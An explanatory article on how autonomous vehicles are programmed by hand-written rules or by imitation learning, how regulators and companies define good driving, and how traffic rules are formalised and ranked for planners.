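# Defining good driving for autonomous vehicles: programming by rules and programming by example

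## The driving task and the two ways of programming it

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do some or all of the driving. In several American cities, such vehicles now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The largest operator is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project. Its vehicles have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Other companies, chiefly Tesla, sell software to private owners who must watch the road while the car drives.

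Somebody has to decide how autonomous vehicles should behave, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how long to wait behind a stopped van. Engineers can write these decisions in code, or they can collect recordings of driving and train a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) to behave similarly. Both methods are difficult. Traffic law is hard to translate into code because it is vague, has unwritten exceptions and sometimes conflicts with itself. People drive imperfectly, and recordings of their driving don't mark which parts are worth copying.

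### The parts of a driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. The chain begins with cameras, radar, satellite positioning and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A localisation module compares the sensor readings with a stored map to locate the vehicle. Perception software finds and classifies nearby objects and estimates their positions and speeds, and prediction software forecasts where each will go over the next several seconds. The planner uses all this to choose a path and a speed. Control software turns the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

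For example, a delivery van has stopped in the lane on a two-way street. Perception labels it a stationary van and detects a cyclist just behind it and an oncoming car 80 metres away. Prediction estimates that the cyclist will swing out around the van in two seconds and that the car will draw level with the van in six. The planner must then choose between waiting and pulling out. The cycle repeats with new sensor data, about 36 times a second in Tesla's case, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez.

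Most of what people would call good or bad driving comes from the planner, and the choice between code and examples matters most there. But the planner depends on the systems upstream of it. If perception misses a cyclist, even a planner designed to yield to cyclists will pull out into the cyclist's path.

### Who is responsible for the driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the system and the human divide the work.

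| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and steps in when necessary |
| 3 | Drives, within stated conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives, within stated conditions, and reaches a safe stop without human help if something fails | Nothing while the system is driving |
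| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Nothing while the system is driving |

The important boundary lies between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the human is the driver and remains responsible for what the car does, including the software's mistakes. Level 2 is usually called supervised driver assistance. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within its stated conditions, and nobody in the vehicle has to watch the road. The company behind the system is therefore responsible for making sure it drives properly. Legal liability after a crash depends on local law, and at Level 3 a person who ignores a request to take over may still be at fault.

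A level describes this division of work, not how well the software drives. With Tesla's FSD (Supervised), the owner picks a destination and the car can then steer, brake, change lanes and handle junctions all the way there. It is still a Level 2 product because the owner must watch and be ready to intervene at any moment. Nebot and Berrio Perez use the trade's informal label for such products, "L2++". Tesla added "Supervised" to the name only in early 2024, as Andrew Miller recounts in *Seeing Like a Sedan*.

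Much the same program can fall on both sides of the boundary. techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said version 15 would bring customers the software already running in the company's robotaxis. To run without a driver, customers' cars would still need to join Tesla's fleet management and stay inside its geofences, the mapped limits of a service area. The British company Wayve also aims at several levels with one product, which the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, describes as stretching from "hands off" assistance at L2+ to "eyes off" driving at Levels 3 and 4. Waymo rejects this route. It argues that improving a driver-assistance product until it no longer needs the driver is "a false summit", and that only a system built for driverless operation will get there. Waymo sells no driver assistance, so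 this view also suits its business.

### Programming by code

In programming by rules, engineers write the conditions and the actions that follow from them. The planner might contain this rule for the stopped van (the numbers are invented): if a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, the oncoming lane is clear for at least 100 metres, and no cyclist is moving out, then pass at no more than 20 km/h; otherwise wait.

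The requirement is written out in that condition, so anyone who can read it can dispute it. A lawyer might object to crossing the centre line at all. A tester can check the vehicle's logs to see whether it kept to the 100 metres. An engineer can change the figure in a minute if it proves too small.

The condition doesn't cover every case. The "van" may be a bus about to pull away, or the last vehicle in a queue at a red light. Each case needs another condition, which has to fit with all the others. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that engineers may spend years adding conditions for rare situations that human drivers handle without much thought. Sensible rules can also conflict. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) showed a road with a giant puddle in the car's own lane and a clear view of an empty oncoming one. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would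 send the car through the water. Someone would have to specify how far the car may enter that lane to avoid a given amount of water, and Elluswamy objects that driving is full of small judgements like this.

### Programming by example

In programming by example, engineers choose data and a training objective and fit a neural network to them, without writing the behaviour down. Each item of data is a demonstration, a recording of a situation and what a human driver did in it. Training a network to reproduce those actions is called imitation learning.

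Training is a long series of small corrections. A simple network might have a single adjustable number, or weight, called *w*, and steer *w* degrees to the left for every metre the car has drifted to the right. In one demonstration, the car had drifted half a metre to the right and the human steered 2 degrees left. If *w* starts at 1, the network's output is 0.5 degrees, which is 1.5 too little. The training program therefore raises *w*, say to 1.75. The output for this demonstration becomes 0.875 degrees, and the gap shrinks to about 1.1. The program then moves on to other demonstrations and returns to this one many times.

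With *N* demonstrations, the quantity that training tries to shrink can be as simple as the average squared gap:

L(w) = (1/N) × Σ ( f(xᵢ, w) − aᵢ )²

Here xᵢ is the situation in demonstration *i*, aᵢ is what the human did, and f(xᵢ, w) is the network's output for that situation. The program uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight slightly to reduce L. A real network has an enormous number of weights, and the program adjusts all of them at each step. The inputs are also very large. In Elluswamy's rough illustration, about two billion pieces of sensor data go in and two numbers come out, the next steering command and the next acceleration.

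If the recorded drivers mostly waited behind a van until the oncoming lane was clear for about 100 metres, the trained network may well do the same. But that figure is not written down anywhere. The behaviour results from the recordings, the training objective and the fitted weights together, and nobody can find the figure by inspecting the weights. An engineer who wants a longer gap has to change the data or the objective, retrain the network, and then test the vehicle to find out what else has changed.

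So the engineers' view of good driving shapes the system through choices that look technical. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a first stage of training on a dataset curated for good driving, and whoever curates it decides what counts as good. The training objective also reflects a judgement, since the formula above penalises steering one degree too far left as much as one degree too far right, even when there is a cyclist on the left. Imitation also works poorly in situations that are rare in the recordings, which is one reason developers usually add a later stage that rewards good outcomes rather than resemblance to human driving.

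Engineers call a driving system end-to-end if one trained network, or a chain of networks trained as a whole, turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. The term causes some confusion. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who says it describes how a system is trained and leaves the architecture open: "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." Training passes the error in the final decision backwards through every module and adjusts each module's weights to reduce it.

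This changes what the modules pass to one another. In older systems, a programmer decided what to record about a nearby vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether its indicator was on, and the planner received nothing else about it. In an end-to-end system, the modules can exchange long strings of numbers that they learn to produce and interpret in training. These carry more information, but an engineer who inspects them may not be able to tell what they mean.

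### From written planners to learned ones

Automated cars are older than the current boom. In 1995 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team sent out a car that drove itself for 95% of a 1,600-kilometre journey on open roads. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later held a series of races. No entrant finished the desert course in 2004, and the best covered 7.4 miles. Five finished in 2005. The 2007 race was held in a mock city, where the vehicles had to obey traffic laws among other traffic. Miller, whose account of this history is mainly about sensors, notes that neural networks became good at finding cars and pedestrians in camera images after 2012.

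Learning therefore took over perception first, while planning stayed largely in hand-written code. Researchers had already trained networks to steer directly from camera images, in the DAVE project of 2004 and Nvidia's successor to it in 2016, but only on fairly simple roads. When Alex Kendall started Wayve in 2017 to build an end-to-end system, most of the industry was running huge hand-written C++ programs, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Tesla was too. Elon Musk was unconvinced by Wayve's approach when he first heard of it, Fortune (2025) reports, and Tesla kept separate modules for perception, planning and control.

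In 2024, Tesla's FSD version 12 replaced thousands of lines of C++ rules with a network trained on data from customers' cars. Waymo moved more gradually, from many specialised models (one for detecting pedestrians, another for traffic lights) to a few large ones. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company once relied heavily on recordings of people driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage in those recordings. Waymo vehicles therefore now learn partly from earlier Waymo driving, with automated corrections where a separate evaluation model has flagged a fault.

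### What the companies say they use in late 2026

Tesla and Wayve make the strongest claims for learning. Tesla's Elluswamy describes one large network that takes in camera video, audio, maps and navigation data and produces the next action. According to Free Press Journal's *Wayve, Uber Launch London's 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers* (2026), Wayve says its driving system learns from experience and doesn't depend on high-definition maps or hand-coded rules. The London taxis, launched in September, still have a person behind the wheel who can take control.

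Waymo uses several large learned models, each with a separate function. One quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and their positions. Another, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A third combines their outputs and generates the path. A separate layer then checks each path against physical limits and traffic law before the vehicle follows it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios adds that the standard he wants for the industry would also favour Waymo because of its long head start.

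Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance chips and software, made a similar argument in 2024 for a compound system that combines written code with several learned components.

Most products mix code and learning, so they are less sharply divided than the dispute suggests. Nvidia's design for Mercedes-Benz runs an end-to-end network beside a classical rule-based program and switches to the rule-based program when confidence in the network drops. Tesla's system also has parts that look hand-written. According to the release notes for version 15, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the system uses learned route choice only at the start and end of a trip for now. The car also slows for speed cameras, but if the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and does not slow there again. Because this behavior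 is a simple condition and action, it is unlikely that anyone trained a network to produce it.

Outsiders have almost no way to tell how much of each vehicle's behaviour comes from code. Waymo calls its checking layer AI-based too, and does not say how much of it consists of explicit rules. techAU notes that Tesla has not published the size of its version 15 network, though Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026) puts the part that outputs driving actions at 3 billion parameters, or weights. Wayve's diagram of its end-to-end model includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI looked for an explanation of what it does and found none.

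## Deciding what counts as good driving

Engineers need a standard of good driving before they write a rule for passing a stopped van or choose which drivers a network should copy. They need the same standard for testing. In Iggulden's *ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo Conference interview* (2024), the Waymo research scientist Azadeh Dinparastdjadid said that agreeing on what society expects is crucial when choosing metrics that flag bad driving.

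A company could require its vehicles to obey traffic law, avoid harm, do what other road users expect, or drive like a careful and competent human. These standards nearly always lead to the same behaviour on an ordinary trip, but the choice between them matters when they lead to different behaviour.

### Four possible standards

Traffic law is the obvious place to start because it already exists. Learner drivers study it, and a tester can check whether a vehicle obeys speed limits and red lights. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, China's representatives at the UN proposed that an ADS should follow the same traffic rules as human drivers in whatever country it operates. The Chinese testing method covers 12 core driving tasks and uses 398 evaluation criteria.

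A driver can obey the law and still drive badly. In New York in 1899, a car hit Henry Bliss as he helped a companion off a streetcar, and he became the first person in the United States to die in a car crash. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) notes that the driver broke no traffic law. The city had no traffic code until 1903. The driver may still have been at fault if he drove into a narrow gap beside a streetcar without slowing for passengers who might step out.

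Avoiding harm is closer to the purpose of traffic law, and it explains why a driver may cross a painted line to avoid hitting a child. But every trip carries some risk, so a car that put safety above everything else would never drive. A company that adopts this standard has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and for whom. For example, a fleet might halve injuries to passengers while slightly increasing injuries to cyclists. Cyclists would have good reason to object even though total harm fell.

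Drivers also need to predict each other. A car that brakes hard on an open road for no visible reason gives the driver behind no warning, whether or not it breaks a law. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues write that conflicts in traffic typically begin when one road user surprises another. But a standard based on expectations could accept bad driving, because people expect a good deal of it, often correctly.

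Comparing an autonomous vehicle with a careful and competent human driver covers situations that no rule-writer foresaw. The benchmark is also familiar because British law already uses it for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. However, this driver is imaginary, so two people may picture quite different drivers, and a company may be tempted to picture one who drives much like its own cars.

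### Speeding and the four layers of road rules

The standards diverge partly because several kinds of rule apply on the road at once. Tennant and colleagues (2021), quoted by Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, sort these rules into four layers. The laws of physics limit what a driver can do, legal rules set what a driver must do, advisory guidance covers what a driver should do, and social norms are what drivers tend to do. The layers overlap, and many habits agree with the law.

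Speeding is a common case where they don't. Suppose a road has a limit of 60 mph and most of the traffic on it does 70. At the physical layer, braking distance is

d = v² / 2a

where v is the speed and a is the rate at which the brakes slow the car. Consumer Reports found in 2021 that the average passenger vehicle needs 132 feet to stop from 60 mph. Because distance grows with the square of speed, the same vehicle needs about 180 feet from 70 mph. If one car starts braking at 60 and another at 70 from the same point, the faster car is still doing about 36 mph where the slower one comes to rest.

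The legal limit is 60, and advice might be to go slower still in rain or fog. The social norm on this road is 70, which conflicts with the law, and a car that keeps to 60 will have a queue of impatient drivers behind it.

The two programming methods would tend to settle this differently. An engineer can type 60 into the code. A network trained on recordings from this road would probably learn to drive at about 70 because the recorded drivers did, even if nobody at the company ever decided that speeding was acceptable. Copying the habit also carries a risk. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite an insurance institute's count of about 12,000 deaths in speed-related crashes in the United States in 2022.

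### Drivership: what road users owe each other

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues propose a way to choose between what drivers do and what they should do. They use "Drivership" to mean driving that meets society's expectations, whether the driver is a person or a machine. They reframe good driving as a question of what road users owe each other, a phrase they take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo and the other three at American universities.

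The paper distinguishes three kinds of expectation. The first two come from Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms:

- **Empirical expectations** are beliefs about what drivers will do, which people form mostly from experience.
- **Normative expectations** are beliefs about what drivers ought to do. They are mutual: each driver expects others to conform and believes that others expect the same in return.
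- **Furtherance expectations** are beliefs about what drivers could do to improve road traffic. This category is the authors' own.

Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* applies all three kinds of expectation to drunk driving. People expect, empirically, that some drivers will be drunk, but they also believe drivers ought to be sober. Expecting sobriety is also a furtherance expectation, because sobriety would save lives.

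The paper's example of a minor motorway collision further distinguishes these expectations. A driver may predict that the other driver will drive off. Many people think both drivers ought to pull onto the shoulder. Some researchers and police forces would prefer both to leave at the next exit, if the cars still run, because vehicles stopped beside fast traffic can cause another crash. If enough people come to see leaving at the exit as a duty, this furtherance expectation will also become a normative one. Seat belt campaigns in the United States similarly changed both what people expected and what they did.

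The authors base good driving on society's shared expectations of what a driver ought to do and plausibly can do. They use braking to illustrate the limit of feasibility. The shortest stop from 60 mph that they cite is 86 feet, by a Ford Mustang, so it would be unreasonable to expect a car to stop in 75 feet. Expecting it to stop in 125 feet is feasible. A stopping distance of 175 feet is easily achievable but worse than what people think a car should manage.

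Good driving in this sense includes both safety and social awareness. The paper calls behaviour safety-centric if it directly affects the chance of an injury. Socially aware behaviour has no clear or immediate link to injury and depends more on custom. For example, merging closely in front of another car may seem rude in one city and normal in another. Safety has priority over courtesy. A safe driver who never lets anyone in can still pass the test, but a driver who courteously stops on a fast road to wave a pedestrian across fails it because the stop is dangerous.

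The paper also separates the quality of the driving from its result. A car may respond properly to another driver's mistake and still end up in a serious crash, and the paper would still consider the risk it posed reasonable. A driver may also behave badly without putting anyone at risk. Engineers should examine both kinds of event, but only driving that is improper and risky counts against the claim that the system is safe.

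### Why a list of virtues is not enough

Instead of using this theory, a company could try to list the qualities of a good driver. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues found many in earlier research, including courtesy, assertiveness, patience, self-confidence, predictability, adaptability and fuel efficiency. In one study they cite, people described a good driver as someone who drives the way they do. ISO 39003, an international standard on ethics for autonomous vehicles, calls on designers to show other road users "respect and kindness", an uncontroversial goal that is hard to program.

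Several of these qualities conflict. A patient driver waits for a large gap in traffic, while an assertive one takes a smaller gap. Context also changes which quality matters most, because a rider on the way to the airport and a child crossing the road have different needs. The paper concludes that there is no agreement on which qualities are best, and that the best ones may change with the circumstances.

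Measuring one quality at a time can make driving worse. Engineers can measure smoothness through jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and treat hard braking as a sign of poor driving, as insurers sometimes do when they set premiums. But drivers often avoid collisions by braking hard, so a system that learned never to do so would give a smoother ride but collide more often.

The Drivership paper does not settle these conflicts either. It leaves aside where normative expectations come from, how much they vary from place to place, and whether people should expect more of a machine than of a human driver. It also accepts that society sometimes has no settled expectation. In an American survey, 19% of respondents thought hands-free phone calls while driving were dangerous, yet 42% supported a law against them.

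A footnote in the paper restricts Drivership to norms that most of the relevant population follows. But the paper also treats driving at a safe speed, anchored by the posted limit, as a normative expectation. On a road where most drivers exceed the limit, the limit would seem to fail the footnote's condition. Engineers who took the condition literally could use it to excuse speeding.

The paper calls for developers, regulators and the public to agree on what automated vehicles should do. Until they do, each developer has to decide which expectations to meet. Waymo has an interest in how people judge its cars, so people outside the company should scrutinize its account of good driving.

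### What regulators require

Regulators have made part of the choice for developers. Under the 2022 text of California's rule, which Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote, a manufacturer must certify that its technology will comply with the state's Vehicle Code and local rules, except when breaking them is necessary to make occupants or other road users safer. The exception covers swerving over a line to avoid a fallen motorcyclist, but not breaking a rule to save time.

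In Britain, section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to draw up a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers".

The government has not yet finalised those principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out ten draft principles in June. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The final statement should go to Parliament for approval in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

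The draft sets the standard at "equivalent", the lowest level the Act allows. That standard is still higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it too low for machines that never get distracted. Companies replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. The Department for Transport agreed, and added that a higher standard would delay vehicles it expects to make the roads safer. One respondent warned that very cautious automated cars might provoke other drivers to drive aggressively.

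The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few automated vehicles to produce reliable statistics, and crash figures would be available only after officials had decided whether to let a vehicle on the road. These are fair objections to using a number for authorisation, but they are weaker against setting one later, when there are more vehicles to count.

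Under the draft, a self-driving vehicle should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards early, behave predictably, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. All four standards described above appear in it, with the careful and competent human driver as the overall benchmark. The draft does not define a careful and competent driver or rank its principles for cases where they conflict. The department admits that its call for evidence produced no clear definition. The Dutch vehicle authority has been more concrete about automated lane-keeping systems, for which it has in mind a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

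Under one of the draft principles, a developer that relies on human driving data to show that its vehicle is safe should use data that represents British drivers who are sober, attentive and follow traffic rules. A company that applied the same standard to its training data would have to exclude recordings of the drivers doing 70 mph on the 60 mph road.

The UN has adopted a similar standard. In June 2026 its vehicle standards forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. One is a global technical regulation. Its draft relied on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and set no single performance figure, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The other is a UN regulation for approving vehicles. The draft quoted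 in the British consultation requires an ADS to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must also show compliance with traffic rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

The approval regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had reported a wait of about a month after the June vote, which doesn't fit this timetable.

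Companies will have room to interpret the standard of a competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that treats this standard as a general concept. Each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept, for instance by comparing its system with a reference driver model or by assessing particular behaviours. The guidance does not treat any approach as better than the others. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard with cars that drive rather differently.

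### A lorry blocks the lane

A delivery lorry has stopped in the only lane on its side of the road. The centre line is a solid double yellow, which drivers may not normally cross. The lorry's driver has gone into a building and could be back in one minute or twenty. An automated taxi with a passenger arrives behind the lorry and can wait or go round.

In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, uses much the same case to show that road rules can conflict. Drivers shouldn't cross the double line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic. A human would go round the lorry, and Waymo's cars now do too.

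A passenger whose taxi is stuck behind a double-parked lorry will usually want it to go round. Jennifer Jeffries, a San Francisco resident who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymo cars, once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Until recently she wouldn't take a Waymo downtown. Drivers queuing behind the taxi also want it to move. If it waits, some of them may overtake both the taxi and the lorry, which keeps them in the oncoming lane for longer than passing the lorry alone.

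Someone driving the other way gains nothing from the manoeuvre. At best they slow down for a second to let the taxi finish, and at worst they collide with it head-on. A pedestrian might step out from in front of the lorry, where the taxi's sensors can't detect them. The car that hit Henry Bliss was in a similar position, because a parked truck had left it so little room that it passed unusually close to the streetcar.

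A regulator would have trouble with this case too. California allows a car to break a traffic rule when safety requires it. On a strict reading, the taxi should wait, because getting a passenger to dinner on time doesn't make anybody safer. A more generous reader could argue that the growing queue is itself a hazard and that the taxi is now obstructing the road.

The draft UN regulation also requires automated vehicles not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to clarify that normal interactions, such as joining from a slip road, can make others adjust their speed without breaching this requirement. By analogy, making an oncoming driver slow slightly might be acceptable, but forcing them to brake hard would be much harder to defend.

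If the view is clear and the other lane is empty, most people would probably let the taxi cross. They are more likely to disagree about how long it should wait first and how large a gap it needs. If engineers cut the required gap from 100 metres to 60, the passenger saves time, but the people outside the taxi bear more of the risk. Engineers could use better data to estimate how much risk the shorter gap adds, but someone would still have to decide whether the saved time is worth the added risk. Engineers can rank the two traffic rules in software, or train the network on drivers who wait longer, but both choices depend on that decision.

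Fraade-Blanar and colleagues borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Someone who might turn out to be the passenger, the oncoming driver or the pedestrian would reject both pulling into a gap that only a hurried passenger would accept and waiting behind the lorry for hours. This still leaves a wide range of acceptable answers from which a company has to choose.

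### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has moved towards shorter waits. For years its cars in San Francisco were known for letting everyone else go first. Ludwick told Bindley that the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive", which he said was necessary to expand in such a busy city. He also thinks that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

Riders and Waymo both benefit from the change. Jeffries now takes Waymos downtown and thinks they drive at least as well as an Uber driver, although they sometimes pass other cars closely enough to startle her. Drivers who used to get stuck behind hesitant Waymos presumably benefit too.

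Some objections come from people outside the car. Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, and it began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its path. He preferred the cars when they followed the law strictly. Sophia Yen, who watched two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel, compared them to an aggressive New York taxi driver. In San Bruno, police pulled over a Waymo for making a U-turn beside a sign that prohibited it. A Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker. The officers could not issue a ticket because California law at the time did not let them cite a car without a driver.

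These individual accounts can't establish whether the newer driving is more dangerous. Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, but that figure doesn't separate the assertive driving from the earlier, cautious driving. It also wouldn't include the incident Schreiber complained about, since the car never touched him.

Ludwick defends crossing the double line partly by appealing to what a human driver would do. That standard causes little trouble in the lorry case, because many people also think going round is reasonable. But plenty of drivers also roll through stop signs, which is illegal. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully, though one San Francisco resident, Cossette Drossler, heard from a friend about a Waymo that didn't. Drossler makes rolling stops herself when she thinks it's safe. She doesn't want to sit behind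 a Waymo that stops completely on an empty street, but she also doesn't entirely trust it to judge when the street is safe.

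## Writing good driving down as rules

A company that has decided how its vehicles should behave still has to put the decision into code. Its programmers start from phrases such as "safe distance", but the planner works with positions, speeds and accelerations, so someone has to define the phrases exactly first. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, thought it nearly impossible to check a vehicle's movements formally against vague phrases like these.

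To define good driving by rules, engineers take a rule from the law, replace its vague words with quantities, list its exceptions, write the result in a form that a computer can check, and rank it against the other rules.

### From a traffic law to a formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, applied all of these steps except the ranking to German motorway rules. They drew on the German road traffic regulation, an international treaty called the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They explain that traffic law is usually imprecise because courts have to judge cases with little evidence. An autonomous vehicle records the traffic around it, which makes a more exact test possible.

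The researchers first rewrote each rule in more exact but still ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it before anyone turned it into mathematics. The rewritten rule on following distance said roughly that a car must stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision, even if those vehicles suddenly stop. The one exception is that if another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car has a fixed time to restore it.

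They then translated the rule into temporal logic, which adds words about time, such as "always" and "until", to the "and", "not" and "if" of ordinary logic. For example, "the car does not enter the junction until the junction is clear" is a statement in temporal logic. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, used linear temporal logic, the basic version, for rules such as those on overtaking. This version can express the order of events but not how long they last. Maierhofer and colleagues needed a time limit for the cut-in exception, so they used metric temporal logic, which can include time limits.

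Their formula for following distance, with shortened names, is:

G ( same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front(ego, o) ∧ ¬O[0, t_c] ( cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(o, ego)) ) ⇒ safe_distance(ego, o) )

Here "ego" is the automated car and "o" is another vehicle. G means "always", O[0, t_c] means "at some moment in the last t_c seconds", and P means "at the moment before". The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ stand for "and", "not" and "implies". The part after O picks out the start of a cut-in, when the other vehicle is cutting in but wasn't a moment earlier. The formula means that, at all times, if another vehicle is ahead in the car's lane and did not start cutting in during the last t_c seconds, the car keeps a safe distance from it. A program can test this at every moment of a recording and report when it is false.

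### The numbers an engineer has to invent

The formula still contains the words "safe distance". The researchers defined it as

d = v² / 2b − v_o² / 2b_o + v·t

where v and v_o are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, b and b_o are the hardest braking each can manage, and t is the car's reaction time. The first and last terms add up to the distance the car needs to stop. The middle term is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while it stops.

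To use this definition and those in their other rules, the researchers had to choose numbers, which their paper labels "user-defined":

| Idea in the rule | Value chosen |
|---|---|
| Time allowed to restore the gap after a cut-in | 3 seconds |
| Reaction time | 0.3 seconds |
| Hardest braking, car and vehicle ahead | 10 and 10.5 m/s² |
| Braking "abruptly" | harder than 2 m/s² |
| Impeding the traffic flow | at least 54 km/h slower than the car could properly go |
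| Congestion | at least three vehicles ahead in the lane doing 10 km/h or less |
| Driving "only slightly" faster than the lane to the left | less than 20 km/h faster |

These choices greatly affect the safe distance. If both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), it is about 7 metres with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and 21 metres with a reaction time of one second. The plain-language rule contains neither distance, so a lawyer who approved the rule would not have approved either one.

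The researchers tested their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long. About 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance, 78% obeyed the speed rule, and 37% obeyed every rule tested. The distance test was fairly lenient because it assumes braking of 10 m/s², while the average passenger vehicle in the Consumer Reports figures cited earlier manages about 9. A vehicle programmed to copy these drivers, without selecting among them, would often follow too closely.

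Exceptions are also hard to write correctly. When another vehicle cuts in too closely, a car may need to brake, but another rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason. The researchers therefore made an exception for a car that is too close to the vehicle ahead. The plain-language version of this braking rule mentions an obstacle in front, but the formula tests only for vehicles. Under the formula, a car that braked hard for a deer on an empty motorway would break the rule.

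*TR2MTL* (2024) describes a system that uses a large language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. This could save engineers much of the work, but someone would still have to choose values such as the 3 seconds and the 0.3.

### Ranking rules that conflict

When every available path breaks some rule, a formula that is only true or false gives a planner little help, because it doesn't show which violation is worse. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled this problem.

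A rule can be written as a score that is zero if a path obeys the rule fully and rises with the seriousness of the breach. A speed-limit rule, for instance, can count the seconds the car spends above the limit, so that a car with a good reason to speed would still do so as briefly as possible. A collision rule can measure the energy the impact transfers to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will slow down as much as it can before it hits anyone.

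A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. The order may be partial, so some pairs of rules can be unranked. The planner treats one path as at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-ranked rule. A plan may therefore break a lower-ranked rule to keep a higher-ranked one, however serious the breach.

Censi and colleagues apply this to a car with an obstacle in its lane. It has four possible paths, and a 1 marks a breach:

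| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: cross the line and leave room | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: cross the line and swing wider | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the rule against getting blocked ranks highest and a preference for short paths ranks lowest, with the other two rules unranked between them. Path A is then the worst of the four, and C beats D because it is shorter. But the rulebook does not rank B against C, since B passes too close and C crosses the line. The developer may choose either by ranking the two middle rules. The car takes B if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and C if clearance ranks higher. NuTonomy's planner produced both paths when the researchers tried the two orders.

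The lorry in the previous section fills the whole lane, so the taxi behind it can only wait or cross the double line. If the rule against getting blocked outranks lane keeping, even a short delay outweighs crossing the line, and the taxi crosses as soon as the collision rules allow. If lane keeping ranks higher, the taxi waits until the lorry leaves. Neither order makes the taxi wait for a while and then cross. An engineer could get that behaviour by keeping the blockage score at zero for, say, the first 30 seconds. A taxi that plans a few seconds ahead would then wait until the 30 seconds were nearly up. The ranking alone would not show this threshold, which matters most to the passenger because it sets the length of the wait.

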